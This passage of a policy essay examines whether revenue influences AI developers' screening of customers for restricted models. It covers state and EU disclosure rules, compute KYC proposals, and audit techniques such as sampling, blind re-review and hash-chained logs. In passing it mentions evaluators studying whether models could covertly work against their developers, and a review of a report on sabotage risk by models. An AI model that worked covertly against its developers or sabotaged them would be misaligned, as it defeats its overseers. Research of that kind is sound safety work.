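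Efing and Hau's comparison of the same issuer across rating agencies could also work for AI. A security company might apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google while spending very different amounts with each. If developers tended to approve the companies that spent the most with them and refuse those that spent the most elsewhere, the applicants' own qualities probably wouldn't explain the pattern. But researchers would need confidential files from all three developers and would have to account for differences between their models and access tiers.

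The lack of an agreed risk score for AI customers is a bigger obstacle. The three rating agencies use broadly comparable scales, and anyone can later check whether borrowers paid on time. Without a shared scale, two AI developers that treat the same applicant differently may just disagree about how risky the applicant is.

Serious misuse is also much rarer than late payment, so researchers would need far more customers to study it. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that large customers misuse a model twice as often as small ones. They need about 1,100 customers in each group if the rates are 4% and 2%, but about 235,000 in each if the rates are 2 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000. Google's Fairwind Program had just over 650 participants in September 2026. Researchers could study minor violations instead, but the customers who commit them may not be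 the ones who would commit serious misuse, such as helping to attack a power grid.

Victims of AI misuse also have less evidence to offer. Pegasus can leave recognisable traces on a phone, but investigators of a break-in will often find no sign of which AI model helped the attacker, or whether any did.

Only a handful of AI developers run trusted access programmes, so there are also few to compare and no established standard for how many reviewers they should employ, how many applicants they should refuse or how quickly they should remove a dangerous customer. TD, by contrast, could be compared with other banks. One consultant found that it took twice as long as the industry average to test its scenarios, and its own managers knew that other banks had introduced safeguards against the Colombian withdrawals. These comparisons made it harder to argue that TD's weaknesses were normal.

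## What must developers disclose, and what more has been proposed?

The main AI laws in the United States and Europe put no duty on developers comparable to that of banks, which must keep records on their customers and report suspicious activity to the government. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to describe how they manage severe risks, and a European code of practice does much the same. None of the four requires a developer to publish its criteria for screening customers, report how many it refuses or explain how it chose its partners.

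| Text | Closest it comes to customer screening | Who receives non-public reports |
|---|---|---|
| California (in force since January 2026) | Published risk framework; general restrictions on a model's use | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York (from January 2027) | The same, with the framework "in detail" | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois (from January 2027, with some duties starting in 2028) | The same as California, plus an annual independent audit | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
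| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Risk framework and model reports, with phased access as an example of a safety measure | The EU's AI Office |

### The state laws

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that includes any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of the model. This covers a ban on using the model to design weapons, but not a decision to turn away one security firm or a special term in one partner's contract.

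Developers must publish a transparency report even when they release a model to only a few organisations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners was probably a deployment, because its purpose was to let them find flaws in their own software. If so, the law would have required a report on the model, but not a list of partners or the reasons for choosing them.

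Outsiders could learn more from the framework, because a large developer must follow what it has written. Suppose a developer writes that two reviewers with no role in sales must approve every customer for its most capable biology model. If a customer gets in with one approval, the developer has broken its own framework. In New York and Illinois, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that writes only that it "considers customer risk" is in almost no danger of a fine. The laws therefore give developers a reason to keep their published screening rules vague. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* may limit this vagueness a little, since it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

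All three states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This could apply to a false claim about screening, but these laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. The harm must meet the same high threshold for deaths or damage as in California's whistleblower rules, and it must come from a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, so a lie about vetting biology customers could break the rule.

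The definition is harder to apply to cyber customers. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack may fall outside it if a criminal gets into a trusted access programme and directs the model at every step. Preventing such attacks is a main purpose of screening cyber customers. A developer might be able to exaggerate its vetting for a cyber programme without breaking this rule, unless its framework also covered the programme.

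Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore recover a redacted screening rule later, though not a refusal that nobody recorded.

The states also receive some information that the public does not. Large developers send them summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months, and developers must report critical safety incidents. Neither type of report covers decisions about customers unless a customer is involved in an incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the other two laws exempt both types of report from public records requests.

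New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement about their ownership. A private company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, which could help outsiders notice when an investor is also a deployment partner. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. Anthropic is now publicly traded, so its statements probably won't show which partners own smaller stakes.

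### The European code

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the code of practice offers one way to meet them. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant to only a small number of providers. The people who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the code.

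The code comes closer to addressing customer screening than the state laws do. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists phased access among the code's examples of safety measures, in which a developer starts with API access for registered users and opens the model further if monitoring goes well. Signatories report the safety measures they have taken to the AI Office, so a developer that relied on vetting would have to describe it. But the code does not set criteria for choosing users or require developers to report how many they refused.

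Signatories must also describe in their frameworks whether, and by what process, input from outside bodies, including governments, influences their decisions to go ahead with a model. This clause seems to cover the US government's request that OpenAI begin GPT-5.6 with a limited preview. But the clause is about releasing a model, so OpenAI could comply without explaining why a particular company was among the first 20 or so partners.

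Article 78 of the Act requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may therefore learn a good deal about a developer's screening that the developer's customers and competitors never see.

The US government has a framework that deals directly with choosing partners, but it has kept the text private. This had upset smaller developers, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

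### Voluntary disclosure

Developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, and some of these mention customer screening. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 committed the company to set criteria for sharing a less restricted model with trusted users, and to show that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. The policy did not commit it to publish the criteria. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed limiting access to trusted users as a possible safeguard.

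Developers also publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In all three states a system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information. System cards often show how frequently the model refuses harmful requests, but not how many customers the company turns away.

Transparency indexes put some pressure on companies to disclose more. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities launched in 2023 with 100 indicators. These included whether a developer disclosed which users it permits, how it enforces its usage policy and whether users can appeal. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers had changed the indicators. Companies can earn points on such an index for publishing a rule even if their staff don't follow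 it.

The most recent promises came on 29 September 2026, when the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of safety controls:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and behaviour
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
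- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

None of the four layers mentions vetting customers. The first, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), refers to monitoring models "during training and deployment" in areas such as cyber security and biosecurity. A company could reasonably treat its customer screening as one of these controls, in which case the board committee would hear about failures, but it could also leave screening out without breaking its promise.

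The auditors and the internal teams report to the board, and the accord does not commit companies to publish the findings. It also sets no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out. President Trump called it "morally binding". So far, it has given people outside these companies a promise of oversight but no new information about customers.

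### What investors learn

US accounting rules require Anthropic, as a listed company, to tell investors when one customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, and how much that customer paid. Anthropic does not have to name the customer. The rules count all federal agencies as a single customer.

This threshold is far too high to help with most questions about screening. At its third-quarter 2026 pace, Anthropic would take in roughly $60 billion a year, so a customer could pay it $5 billion a year without reaching 10%. Customers that do reach 10% may be cloud platforms, whose payments could combine the spending of thousands of smaller businesses.

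The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also requires a company to describe any dependence on particular customers, including governments, if investors need this to understand the business. The company must normally publicly file contracts on which it substantially depends, although it can remove sensitive terms. Neither rule covers a profitable customer that the company could replace.

Another SEC rule, more relevant to conflicts of interest, requires companies to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director, a senior executive or an owner of more than 5% of the shares has a material interest. If a deployment partner were also a large shareholder, investors might learn how much business it did with the developer. SK Telecom's investment in Anthropic made its access to Mythos look questionable, but its stake was probably much smaller than 5%, so the rule would not have covered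 it.

These rules exist to warn investors about possible losses. They can help an outsider identify a few very important customers, but an account's size doesn't show its risk rating or whether anyone ignored that rating.

### A study of academic programmes

Researchers can measure what an organisation discloses even when they cannot see its decisions. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) measures disclosure by programmes that give academics free or cheap access to AI. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, collected the public terms of 15 programmes on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that met criteria she had set beforehand. AI developers ran six of the ten.

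Two separate coding passes, both assisted by an AI model, then recorded what each programme's terms covered, and omissions counted as findings.

| Finding | Programmes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Stated at least one eligibility condition | 9 |
| Excluded some types of institution | 5 |
| Did not state how long access lasts | 6 |
| Reported nothing about use or results | 7 |
| Did not state who is liable for use | 5 or 7, depending on the pass |
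| Did not establish a clear path from award to use without further action by the institution | 8 or 9, depending on the pass |

Each pass found only three hidden requirements for institutions across all ten programmes, though Lavinda had expected many. The programmes were mostly clear about who could apply but much less clear about what happened after an award.

She also followed one case at an American university, where she was the lead researcher. A developer had awarded her team a workspace with 25 seats. University policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools, so she asked for permission. Eighteen days later she had received an automatic ticket but no decision. The developer could report that it had granted the team access, even though the university had not authorised the team's planned use. Counts of customers accepted into a trusted access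 programme could mislead in the same way if many of them never used the model.

The results are less firm where the coders had to interpret the terms. On whether a researcher could go straight from award to use, the two passes gave the same answer for 5 of 10 programmes. Given how often each pass used each answer, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 3.1. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was therefore low:

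(0.5 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.275

The coders agreed perfectly on simpler questions, such as which programmes excluded certain types of institution. The sample is also small and mostly American, and Lavinda has access through one of the programmes she studied.

Lavinda's method would suit trusted access programmes, but her results do not easily transfer to them. Most of the ten programmes she studied hand out seats, credits or computing time. Only one, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, exists mainly to vet users for sensitive capabilities. (Its approvals last a year, or about six months for high-risk work.) She also excluded any programme that hid its terms behind a login or required applicants to talk to sales staff. That made sense for her question, but a study of customer screening that did the same would miss some of the programmes where revenue is most likely to matter.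 A study of public terms can establish whether a developer published its criteria, but not whether reviewers used them.

She recommended that universities publish how they approve outside AI awards, including a named entry point, who makes the decision, what evidence is required, how long a response should take and how to appeal. Developers could publish the same details for their own programmes. Anthropic already publishes the evidence it requires and its target response times for its cyber programme, but says little about who makes the decision. Publishing these details would let applicants check whether staff had followed the procedure and would give attackers little help.

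### Customer checks for computing providers

The most developed proposals for KYC duties in AI apply to companies that rent out computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require these companies to identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a frontier model. It suggests an initial threshold of about the amount used to train GPT-4, which would have affected only a handful of models at the time.

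Under Egan and Heim's proposal, a provider would check a customer's registration, directors and owners, ask what the computing power was for, and watch for use that did not match the stated purpose. It would report customers to the government if they fit a high-risk profile, for example because their funding was unclear or they had strong links to a country of concern. The proposal's definition of an owner, borrowed from US financial rules, includes anyone who controls at least 25% of a company, about half the threshold in Anthropic's ownership rule.

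Providers would also keep records of the access they granted or denied. This part of the proposal would help most with customer screening, because it would create evidence about refusals as well as acceptances.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) went further in *Governing Through the Cloud*, arguing that computing providers could secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and cut off those who break the rules. Regulators would then depend less on what AI companies report about themselves. Providers already know how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so they could often tell training from ordinary use without reading the customer's data.

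Under these schemes, however, cloud suppliers would do the checking, and the customer being checked would often be a developer such as OpenAI. Heim and colleagues left out services that sell access to ready-made models, which is how most API customers use AI, though they noted that the same roles could help if governments chose to regulate those services. To cover a developer's own customers, a law based on this work would have to move the duty to check from the company that rents out chips to the company that sells access to the model.

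The US Commerce Department proposed a partial version in January 2024 that would require cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train certain powerful models. The proposal rested partly on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 before the department had issued a final rule. The revocation did not end the proposal, because a separate order from January 2021 also supports the identity checks, but its future is unclear.

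### A minimum disclosure table

No law or proposal described above calls for developers to provide the figures an outsider would need to investigate whether revenue affects screening. The table lists possible figures, synthesized from the record-keeping in the KYC proposals, Lavinda's point about measuring what happens after an award, and the kinds of evidence that exposed problems at banks and rating agencies.

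| Item | What the developer would publish | What it would tell a regulator in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Number for each programme and tier, including organisations it considered inviting | Names, dates and the route each applicant used |
| Acceptances | Number approved, and number that went on to use the model | Risk rating of each customer |
| Refusals by reason | Number under broad headings, such as unconfirmed identity, unsuitable use or weak security | The evidence behind each refusal |
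| Revenue band | Acceptance rates for small, medium and large customers at each risk rating, where the groups are big enough | The same rates for every group, with actual amounts |
| Overrides | Number of decisions that went against the risk rating, in each direction | Who approved each one and why |
| Appeals | Number made and number that succeeded | Revenue band of each applicant who appealed |
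| Conflicts of interest | Number of applicants that were investors, suppliers, resellers or competitors, and how many got in | Names and the size of each tie |

The row on revenue matters most. Suppose a programme accepts 480 of 800 small customers and 18 of 20 large ones. The acceptance rates are 60% and 90%, but large customers may be safer, which could explain the gap. Suppose also that, among applicants rated medium risk, the developer accepted 80 of 200 small customers and 9 of 10 large ones. The acceptance rates at the same risk rating are then 40% and 90%. If each of those large applicants had also had a 40% chance, the probability of at least nine of the ten getting in would have been only about 0.2%.

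This would be a strong reason to investigate, but it would not prove that anyone put revenue first, since the large customers might have protected far more people. The opposite result would not clear the developer either, because staff who wanted to please a large customer could have given it a lower risk rating from the start. The overrides row has a similar weakness. A developer might report no overrides because nobody went against a rating, or because managers asked reviewers to change the rating first.

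Under the disclosure rule, somebody must record what each applicant is likely to spend, but reviewers might then see a figure they are supposed to ignore. To avoid this, finance staff could add the revenue band after the decision, using an estimate from the date of the application. Later spending would be a poor substitute because refused applicants have none.

### Privacy, trade secrets and evasion

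Most of the published columns would reveal nothing about individuals. Applicants hand over identity documents, details of their staff and sometimes evidence of their security weaknesses, but a developer can publish the number of refusals without releasing any of this. Small groups would be easier to identify. If a programme had only three very large applicants with a medium risk rating, their competitors could guess who they were. Statistical agencies usually withhold figures for groups that small. Here that would hide the customers for whom developers are most tempted to make exceptions, so the regulator would need to see those figures.

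Developers could also object that the figures are trade secrets, since competitors would like to know how many companies apply to each programme and how much they spend. Publishing the figures in broad ranges, after a delay of six months or a year, would remove much of their commercial value. Competitors would probably gain less from learning how many appeals succeeded.

The risk of evasion depends on how much detail a developer discloses. Some bank customers avoided the $10,000 reporting threshold by splitting their cash into smaller deposits, which the US later made a crime. Egan and Heim expected AI companies to split their purchases of computing power in the same way, perhaps among several providers. Someone who knew that applicants below a certain budget got a lighter check could split one application into several, so developers should keep such limits secret. Publishing how many applicants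 a developer refused because it could not confirm their identity would not show others how to pass.

Developers could also manipulate published figures. For example, a developer that wanted to look careful could raise its refusal rate by encouraging applicants who had no chance of approval. Splitting the figures by risk rating would make this easier to notice, but the developer assigns the ratings, so a regulator would still need to look at some of the files.

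### Reporting to a regulator

Confidential reporting would resolve much of the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny, because a regulator could see names, amounts and reasons without exposing them to attackers or competitors. The regulator could also compare developers' decisions and notice if one company refused an applicant as too dangerous and another accepted it a week later for a large fee. Neither developer's own files would show this. Egan and Heim suggested that computing providers share information with each other to catch such cases, but warned that competition law might restrict this. Reporting to a public authority instead might avoid some of that difficulty.

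New York may have the simplest route, because it might be able to ask for screening figures without a new law. The office that will administer the RAISE Act can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if these would help safety and transparency. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and makes many of them certify each year that their transaction monitoring systems meet its rules. Developers could argue in court that a rule on ordinary refusals goes beyond the act's purpose of reducing catastrophic risk. A requirement limited to the models and customers that could plausibly cause a catastrophe would be easier to defend.

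From 2028 the office must also publish an annual report with combined, anonymized information about safety incidents, and it can include anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. If it included the acceptance and refusal figures, outsiders would get numbers that a public body had received and could question, instead of ones each company had chosen to release.

The public would still have to trust the regulator. The federal government buys AI models and helps decide who can use some of them, so it would be a poor sole judge of whether a developer had favoured a powerful customer. A state office has a weaker conflict of interest but may know less about foreign intelligence threats.

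A regulator also needs enough people to read what it receives. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Companies may ignore a reporting law that regulators don't enforce. For more than a decade after US banks first had to report large cash transactions, regulators did little to enforce the rule, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply only after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

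## How could an audit show that risk drove the decisions?

A regulator that receives a developer's acceptance and refusal figures still needs someone to check them against the developer's files. An independent auditor could do that and publish conclusions without releasing the files. Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside reviewers deeper access in autumn 2026, but the work they announced focuses on how models behave rather than who gets to use them.

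### What auditors examine now

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit of a developer can give. Auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them at the lowest level and try to rule out deliberate deception at the highest.

| Level | Length | Evidence about decisions | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
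| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Some internal information about one system | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Decision records, escalation logs and interviews across departments | Problems in files they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years | Any decision, with safety exceptions reviewed as they happen | Collusion or compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
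| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the two highest levels not yet feasible.

Customer screening fits the aims of such an audit, since intentional misuse is one of the four risks the proposal covers. The proposal also warns that auditors who examine only a company's main product may overlook riskier versions, such as previews built for partners. Its list of evidence includes approval emails, request tickets, escalation threads and decision logs, but not customer applications. None of the levels includes a test of whether revenue affected who got access. An auditor could therefore review the records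 behind a model's release without reading any customer's file.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, carried out one of the first audits that Brundage and colleagues place at level 1 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It also saw an unredacted document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. An auditor could do the same for screening criteria that a developer wants to keep secret.

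Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. That access might let the team see screening records, but Anthropic describes the purpose as assessing the risks of building its models.

OpenAI has made agreements with four evaluators, but none of their tasks concerns how it chooses customers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, Goodfire will analyse models during training, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

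The companies behind September's White House accord have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The standards may show whether customer screening counts as a safety control.

Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether they comply with the state's rules on risk frameworks and transparency. The Illinois act does not mention customer screening, so auditors would examine it mainly if a developer's framework listed it as a way to reduce catastrophic risk.

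Under the act the Illinois General Assembly passed, the auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor's report must cover material departures from the rules, internal controls, methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to state officials, who have no explicit right under the act to see the full report. If the developer redacted a passage about a large customer, officials might never read it.

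Under *The Frontier Act*, a federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office, licensed organisations would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks, governance and risk monitoring are adequate. These assessments too could cover screening, but the bill would not require them to.

An audit of customer selection would therefore need its own procedure. Most of it would be possible with the access that level 2 provides.

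### Collecting every decision

The auditor first needs a complete list of decisions. A safety team's archive of approved applications would probably omit the most interesting cases, such as accounts opened without a review or companies that sales staff discouraged from applying.

To find these cases, the auditor can compare records that different departments keep for their own purposes:

- **Access permissions** show which accounts can use a restricted model. Each should have a decision record dated before its access began.
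- **Web forms and identity checks** show who applied, including people the developer refused. If an outside company checks the IDs, it has its own count.
- **The sales team's customer database** shows which organisations asked about access but never reached the safety team.
- **Invitation lists** show which organisations the developer considered for a scheme such as Project Glasswing, including those it decided not to invite.
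- **Exception requests** show who asked for lighter checks or an exemption from data retention, and what happened.

Suppose 1,000 organisations have access to a model but the safety team can produce only 988 files. The missing 12 may be clerical errors, or they may be the most important cases in the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company withholds information without a good reason. For screening, this would mean counting an unexplained missing file as a failure.

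The auditor should look at all of the sales staff's requests for exceptions, including those the safety team turned down. If sales asked for 40 exceptions and got two, the safety team could evidently say no, but if it got 38, the auditor should find out whether the safety team had any real say. Some requests will not appear on any form because people made them by phone or in a meeting. To find these, the auditor can search messages from the days around a decision and interview the people involved, as investigators did at TD Bank.

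### Choosing which files to read

An auditor cannot study thousands of files closely, but a random sample can reveal a lot. Assume for illustration that 1% of decisions were revenue overrides. A file chosen at random then has a 99% chance of not being one, so the chance that 300 files include at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The size of the sample matters much more than the share of decisions it covers, so 300 files would work about as well for 100,000 decisions as for 10,000. They would work even better in a small programme. If there were six overrides among 600 decisions, a sample of 300 files would have a more than 98% chance of including at least one of them.

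If the sample of 300 files contained no overrides, that would be good evidence that fewer than 1% of decisions were overrides. It would not rule out a rate of 0.1%, because a sample of that size would miss every override about 74% of the time. At that rate, the auditor would need about 3,000 files for a 95% chance of including at least one override.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises an override when reading its file. If overrides are recognisable from only half of their files, the chance of finding at least one among 300 files falls from 95% to about 78%.

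A purely random sample is also inefficient, because developers have the most reason to make exceptions for a few very large customers. Suppose a developer made 10,000 decisions, 100 of them about very large customers, and all ten of its overrides were among those 100. A random sample of 300 decisions would have only about a 26% chance of including at least one override. An auditor who read all 100 large-customer files and 300 others would see all ten.

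The auditor should read every file on the largest customers, on investors and suppliers, and on anyone for whom sales staff requested an exception, then read a random sample of the rest. The developer should hand over the full list of files before it learns which ones the auditor will choose, so that nobody can tidy them up first.

### Deciding again without the revenue

Many overrides would leave no obvious trace, because a manager who wants to approve a valuable customer can write a respectable reason in the file. To find them, the auditor can have a panel of outside experts make the decisions again without knowing what each customer was worth:

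1. An editor who is not on the panel removes contract values, spending estimates and sales notes from the files, along with the original risk rating and outcome.
2. At least two panel members apply the developer's written criteria to each file, using only the evidence that staff had at the time.
3. The auditor compares the panel's decisions with the originals for small and large customers separately.

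The table shows invented results.

| | Small customers | Large customers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted customers reviewed again | 200 | 100 |
| Panel would have refused | 10 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
| Refused applicants reviewed again | 200 | 40 |
| Panel would have accepted | 30 (15%) | 2 (5%) |

Experts disagree about borderline cases, so an auditor should expect the panel to reverse some decisions. Here the panel would have refused a fifth of the large customers that the developer accepted, four times the share for small customers. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand tries. Among applicants that the developer refused, the panel would have accepted a larger share of the small ones than of the large ones, but only 40 were large, so that difference could be chance. A developer that tolerated more risk from customers who brought in more revenue would produce this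 pattern. A panel that could not see revenue would reverse such a developer's decisions on two applicants from the earlier example, refusing the large, risky applicant F and accepting the small, fairly safe applicant C.

The pattern might arise only because large customers' cases are harder to judge. The auditor can check by giving the same files to a second panel. If the two panels disagree on 20% of the large customers and only 5% of the small ones, difficulty could explain much of the gap, but it can't if they disagree on 5% of each group.

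Hiding an applicant's revenue is difficult because a panel member who reads that the applicant makes a popular operating system will know that the company is large. The editor can't just delete that fact, because protecting the system's users may be a good reason to grant access. Instead, the editor could write that a flaw in the applicant's software could affect more than 100 million people, which would show the benefit of granting access without revealing the name. After each decision, panel members could guess the applicant's size. If they guessed right much more often than chance, the auditor would know that the hiding had failed. It would probably fail for the most famous companies.

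If the developer's reviewers normally see spending estimates, an auditor could also run an experiment on them. Some reviewers would get a file with a low estimate and others the same file with a high one, so a difference in approval rates would show that the estimate affected their decisions. The auditor would have to mix the altered files with real applications so that reviewers did not know which ones were tests. This experiment would avoid the false identities that make test purchases legally risky.

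The panel can judge only the evidence in the file. If staff asked large customers fewer questions, the panel might see nothing worrying because nobody had looked. The auditor should compare how many checks staff ran on customers of different sizes that appeared equally risky. Because the panel applies the developer's criteria, it would also repeat any bias in them, so some members should rate the risk by their own standards as well.

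This would take a lot of work, but large developers could afford it. Reviewing each of the 540 files in the table twice, at two hours per review, would take 2,160 hours, slightly more than one person's working year. A level 2 audit costing $1 million would equal less than ten minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

### Comparing later misuse

An outcome test compares how often accepted customers later misuse the model across different groups. The economist Gary Becker proposed this kind of test for discrimination in lending. If a bank holds one group of borrowers to a stricter standard, the members it accepts should repay more reliably. Similarly, if a developer holds large customers to a looser standard, an auditor might expect those it accepts to misuse its models more often.

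The test can give the wrong answer even with perfect data. Imagine that a developer accepts anyone whose chance of misusing the model is 5% or less, whatever they pay. Half of its small customers have a 1% chance and half a 4% chance, while 90% of its large customers have a 1% chance and 10% a 4% chance. These numbers are illustrative. The averages are

small customers: 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 4% = 2.5%

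large customers: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%

The developer applied the same limit to everyone, but the test wrongly suggests that it was more lenient with small customers, because they misuse the model almost twice as often. The average misuse rates differ because they depend on all accepted customers, including those far below the limit, and not just on where the limit is. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality.

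Comparing average risk can also hide a real override. If the developer made exceptions for some large customers with a 7% chance of misuse, 85% of its large customers might have a 1% chance, 10% a 4% chance and 5% a 7% chance. Their average would be 1.6%, still well below the 2.5% average for small customers. The developer would pass the test even though one in twenty of its large customers exceeded the risk limit.

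A better test would look at customers close to the cutoff for acceptance. If the developer assigned applications to reviewers at random, the auditor could compare lenient reviewers with strict ones. Suppose strict reviewers accept 500 of 1,000 small applicants, and 10 of the 500 later misuse the model. Lenient reviewers accept 600 of another 1,000, and 15 of the 600 misuse it. The lenient reviewers' extra 100 customers account for the extra five cases, so small applicants near the cutoff have a misuse rate of about 5%. If the same calculation gave 10% for large applicants, that would suggest the developer held them to a lower standard. This method works only if lenient reviewers would accept everyone that strict reviewers would. It also requires far more customers than trusted access programmes have, so an auditor could probably use it only for minor violations on ordinary accounts.

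Unequal monitoring also distorts any comparison of misuse between customers. If 2% of both small and large customers misuse a model, but monitoring catches half of the cases among small customers and a fifth among large ones, the recorded rates are 1% and 0.4%. Large customers then look safer because the developer sees less of what they do. This could easily happen, since some organisations are exempt from data retention and staff may hesitate to record a valuable customer's behaviour as a violation.

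To reduce this problem, the auditor could send the same harmless test requests, designed to trigger an alert, from accounts with each type of monitoring and count how many the system flagged. A panel could also classify suspicious activity without knowing which customer was responsible. Neither method would recover data that the developer never stored. Economists who studied credit ratings largely avoided this problem, because lenders record late payments for every borrower.

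### Preventing later changes to the records

An auditor reviewing a decision a year later needs to know that nobody has rewritten the file. Tamper-evident logs reveal such changes with a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short string of characters, or fingerprint. Repeating the calculation on the same record gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one. With a well-designed function, nobody can feasibly construct another record with the same fingerprint.

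Suppose that on 3 March a reviewer rejects an applicant with a risk score of 7, and the developer publishes the record's fingerprint that day. A week later, a sales director complains and someone changes the score to 4. The auditor then calculates the altered file's fingerprint and finds that it doesn't match the published one. Staff could still legitimately change their minds, but they would have to add a new record and keep the old one.

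The log should also link the records together by including each fingerprint in the next calculation:

fingerprint 2 = hash(record 2 + fingerprint 1)

If someone removed or changed record 1, the published fingerprint for record 2 would no longer match either. The fingerprints reveal almost nothing about applicants if the developer adds a long random number to each record before calculating its fingerprint. Without that number, a competitor could guess a short record's contents, calculate the fingerprint and check whether it matched the published one.

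Brundage and colleagues reserve tamper-evident logging for level 4, which they thought might be possible by late 2027. But they mean logs covering a developer's entire computing infrastructure. Fingerprinting a few thousand decision records is far simpler, and public logs already use similar methods to expose wrongly issued website security certificates.

A fingerprint shows that a record existed by a certain date and that nobody has changed it since, but not that staff wrote it honestly. If the sales director phoned before 3 March and persuaded the reviewer to write down a 4, the log would preserve the false score. A fingerprint also can't show that staff recorded every decision. To make missing records less likely, the developer could program its systems to grant access only when a fingerprinted record exists, and the auditor could test whether anyone had bypassed the rule.

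### Keeping sales staff out of the decision

An auditor should check who could influence the outcome as well as who signed the form. Sales staff often know useful things about a customer, such as who runs its security team, so it makes sense to let them submit facts. But they shouldn't set the risk rating, choose the reviewer or help write the criteria. Reviewers should finish the rating before anyone shows them a price, and the fingerprinted log would help prove that they did.

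Exceptions will sometimes be justified. A named executive outside the sales department should approve each one, give a written reason and report it to a board committee. The auditor can check whether that executive's bonus depends on sales, and whether reviewers who refused large customers later lost responsibilities or were passed over for promotion.

Auditors can use access logs to check whether reviewers opened a customer's contract before rating its risk, but not to find out what reviewers heard informally from colleagues. They should also look for understaffing of the kind that weakened TD Bank's checks.

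Even complete separation would not remove every commercial interest, because safety staff often own shares in the company. One ordinary customer hardly affects the value of those shares, so owning them matters much less than a sales commission would. It could matter more for a partnership that investors were watching closely.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

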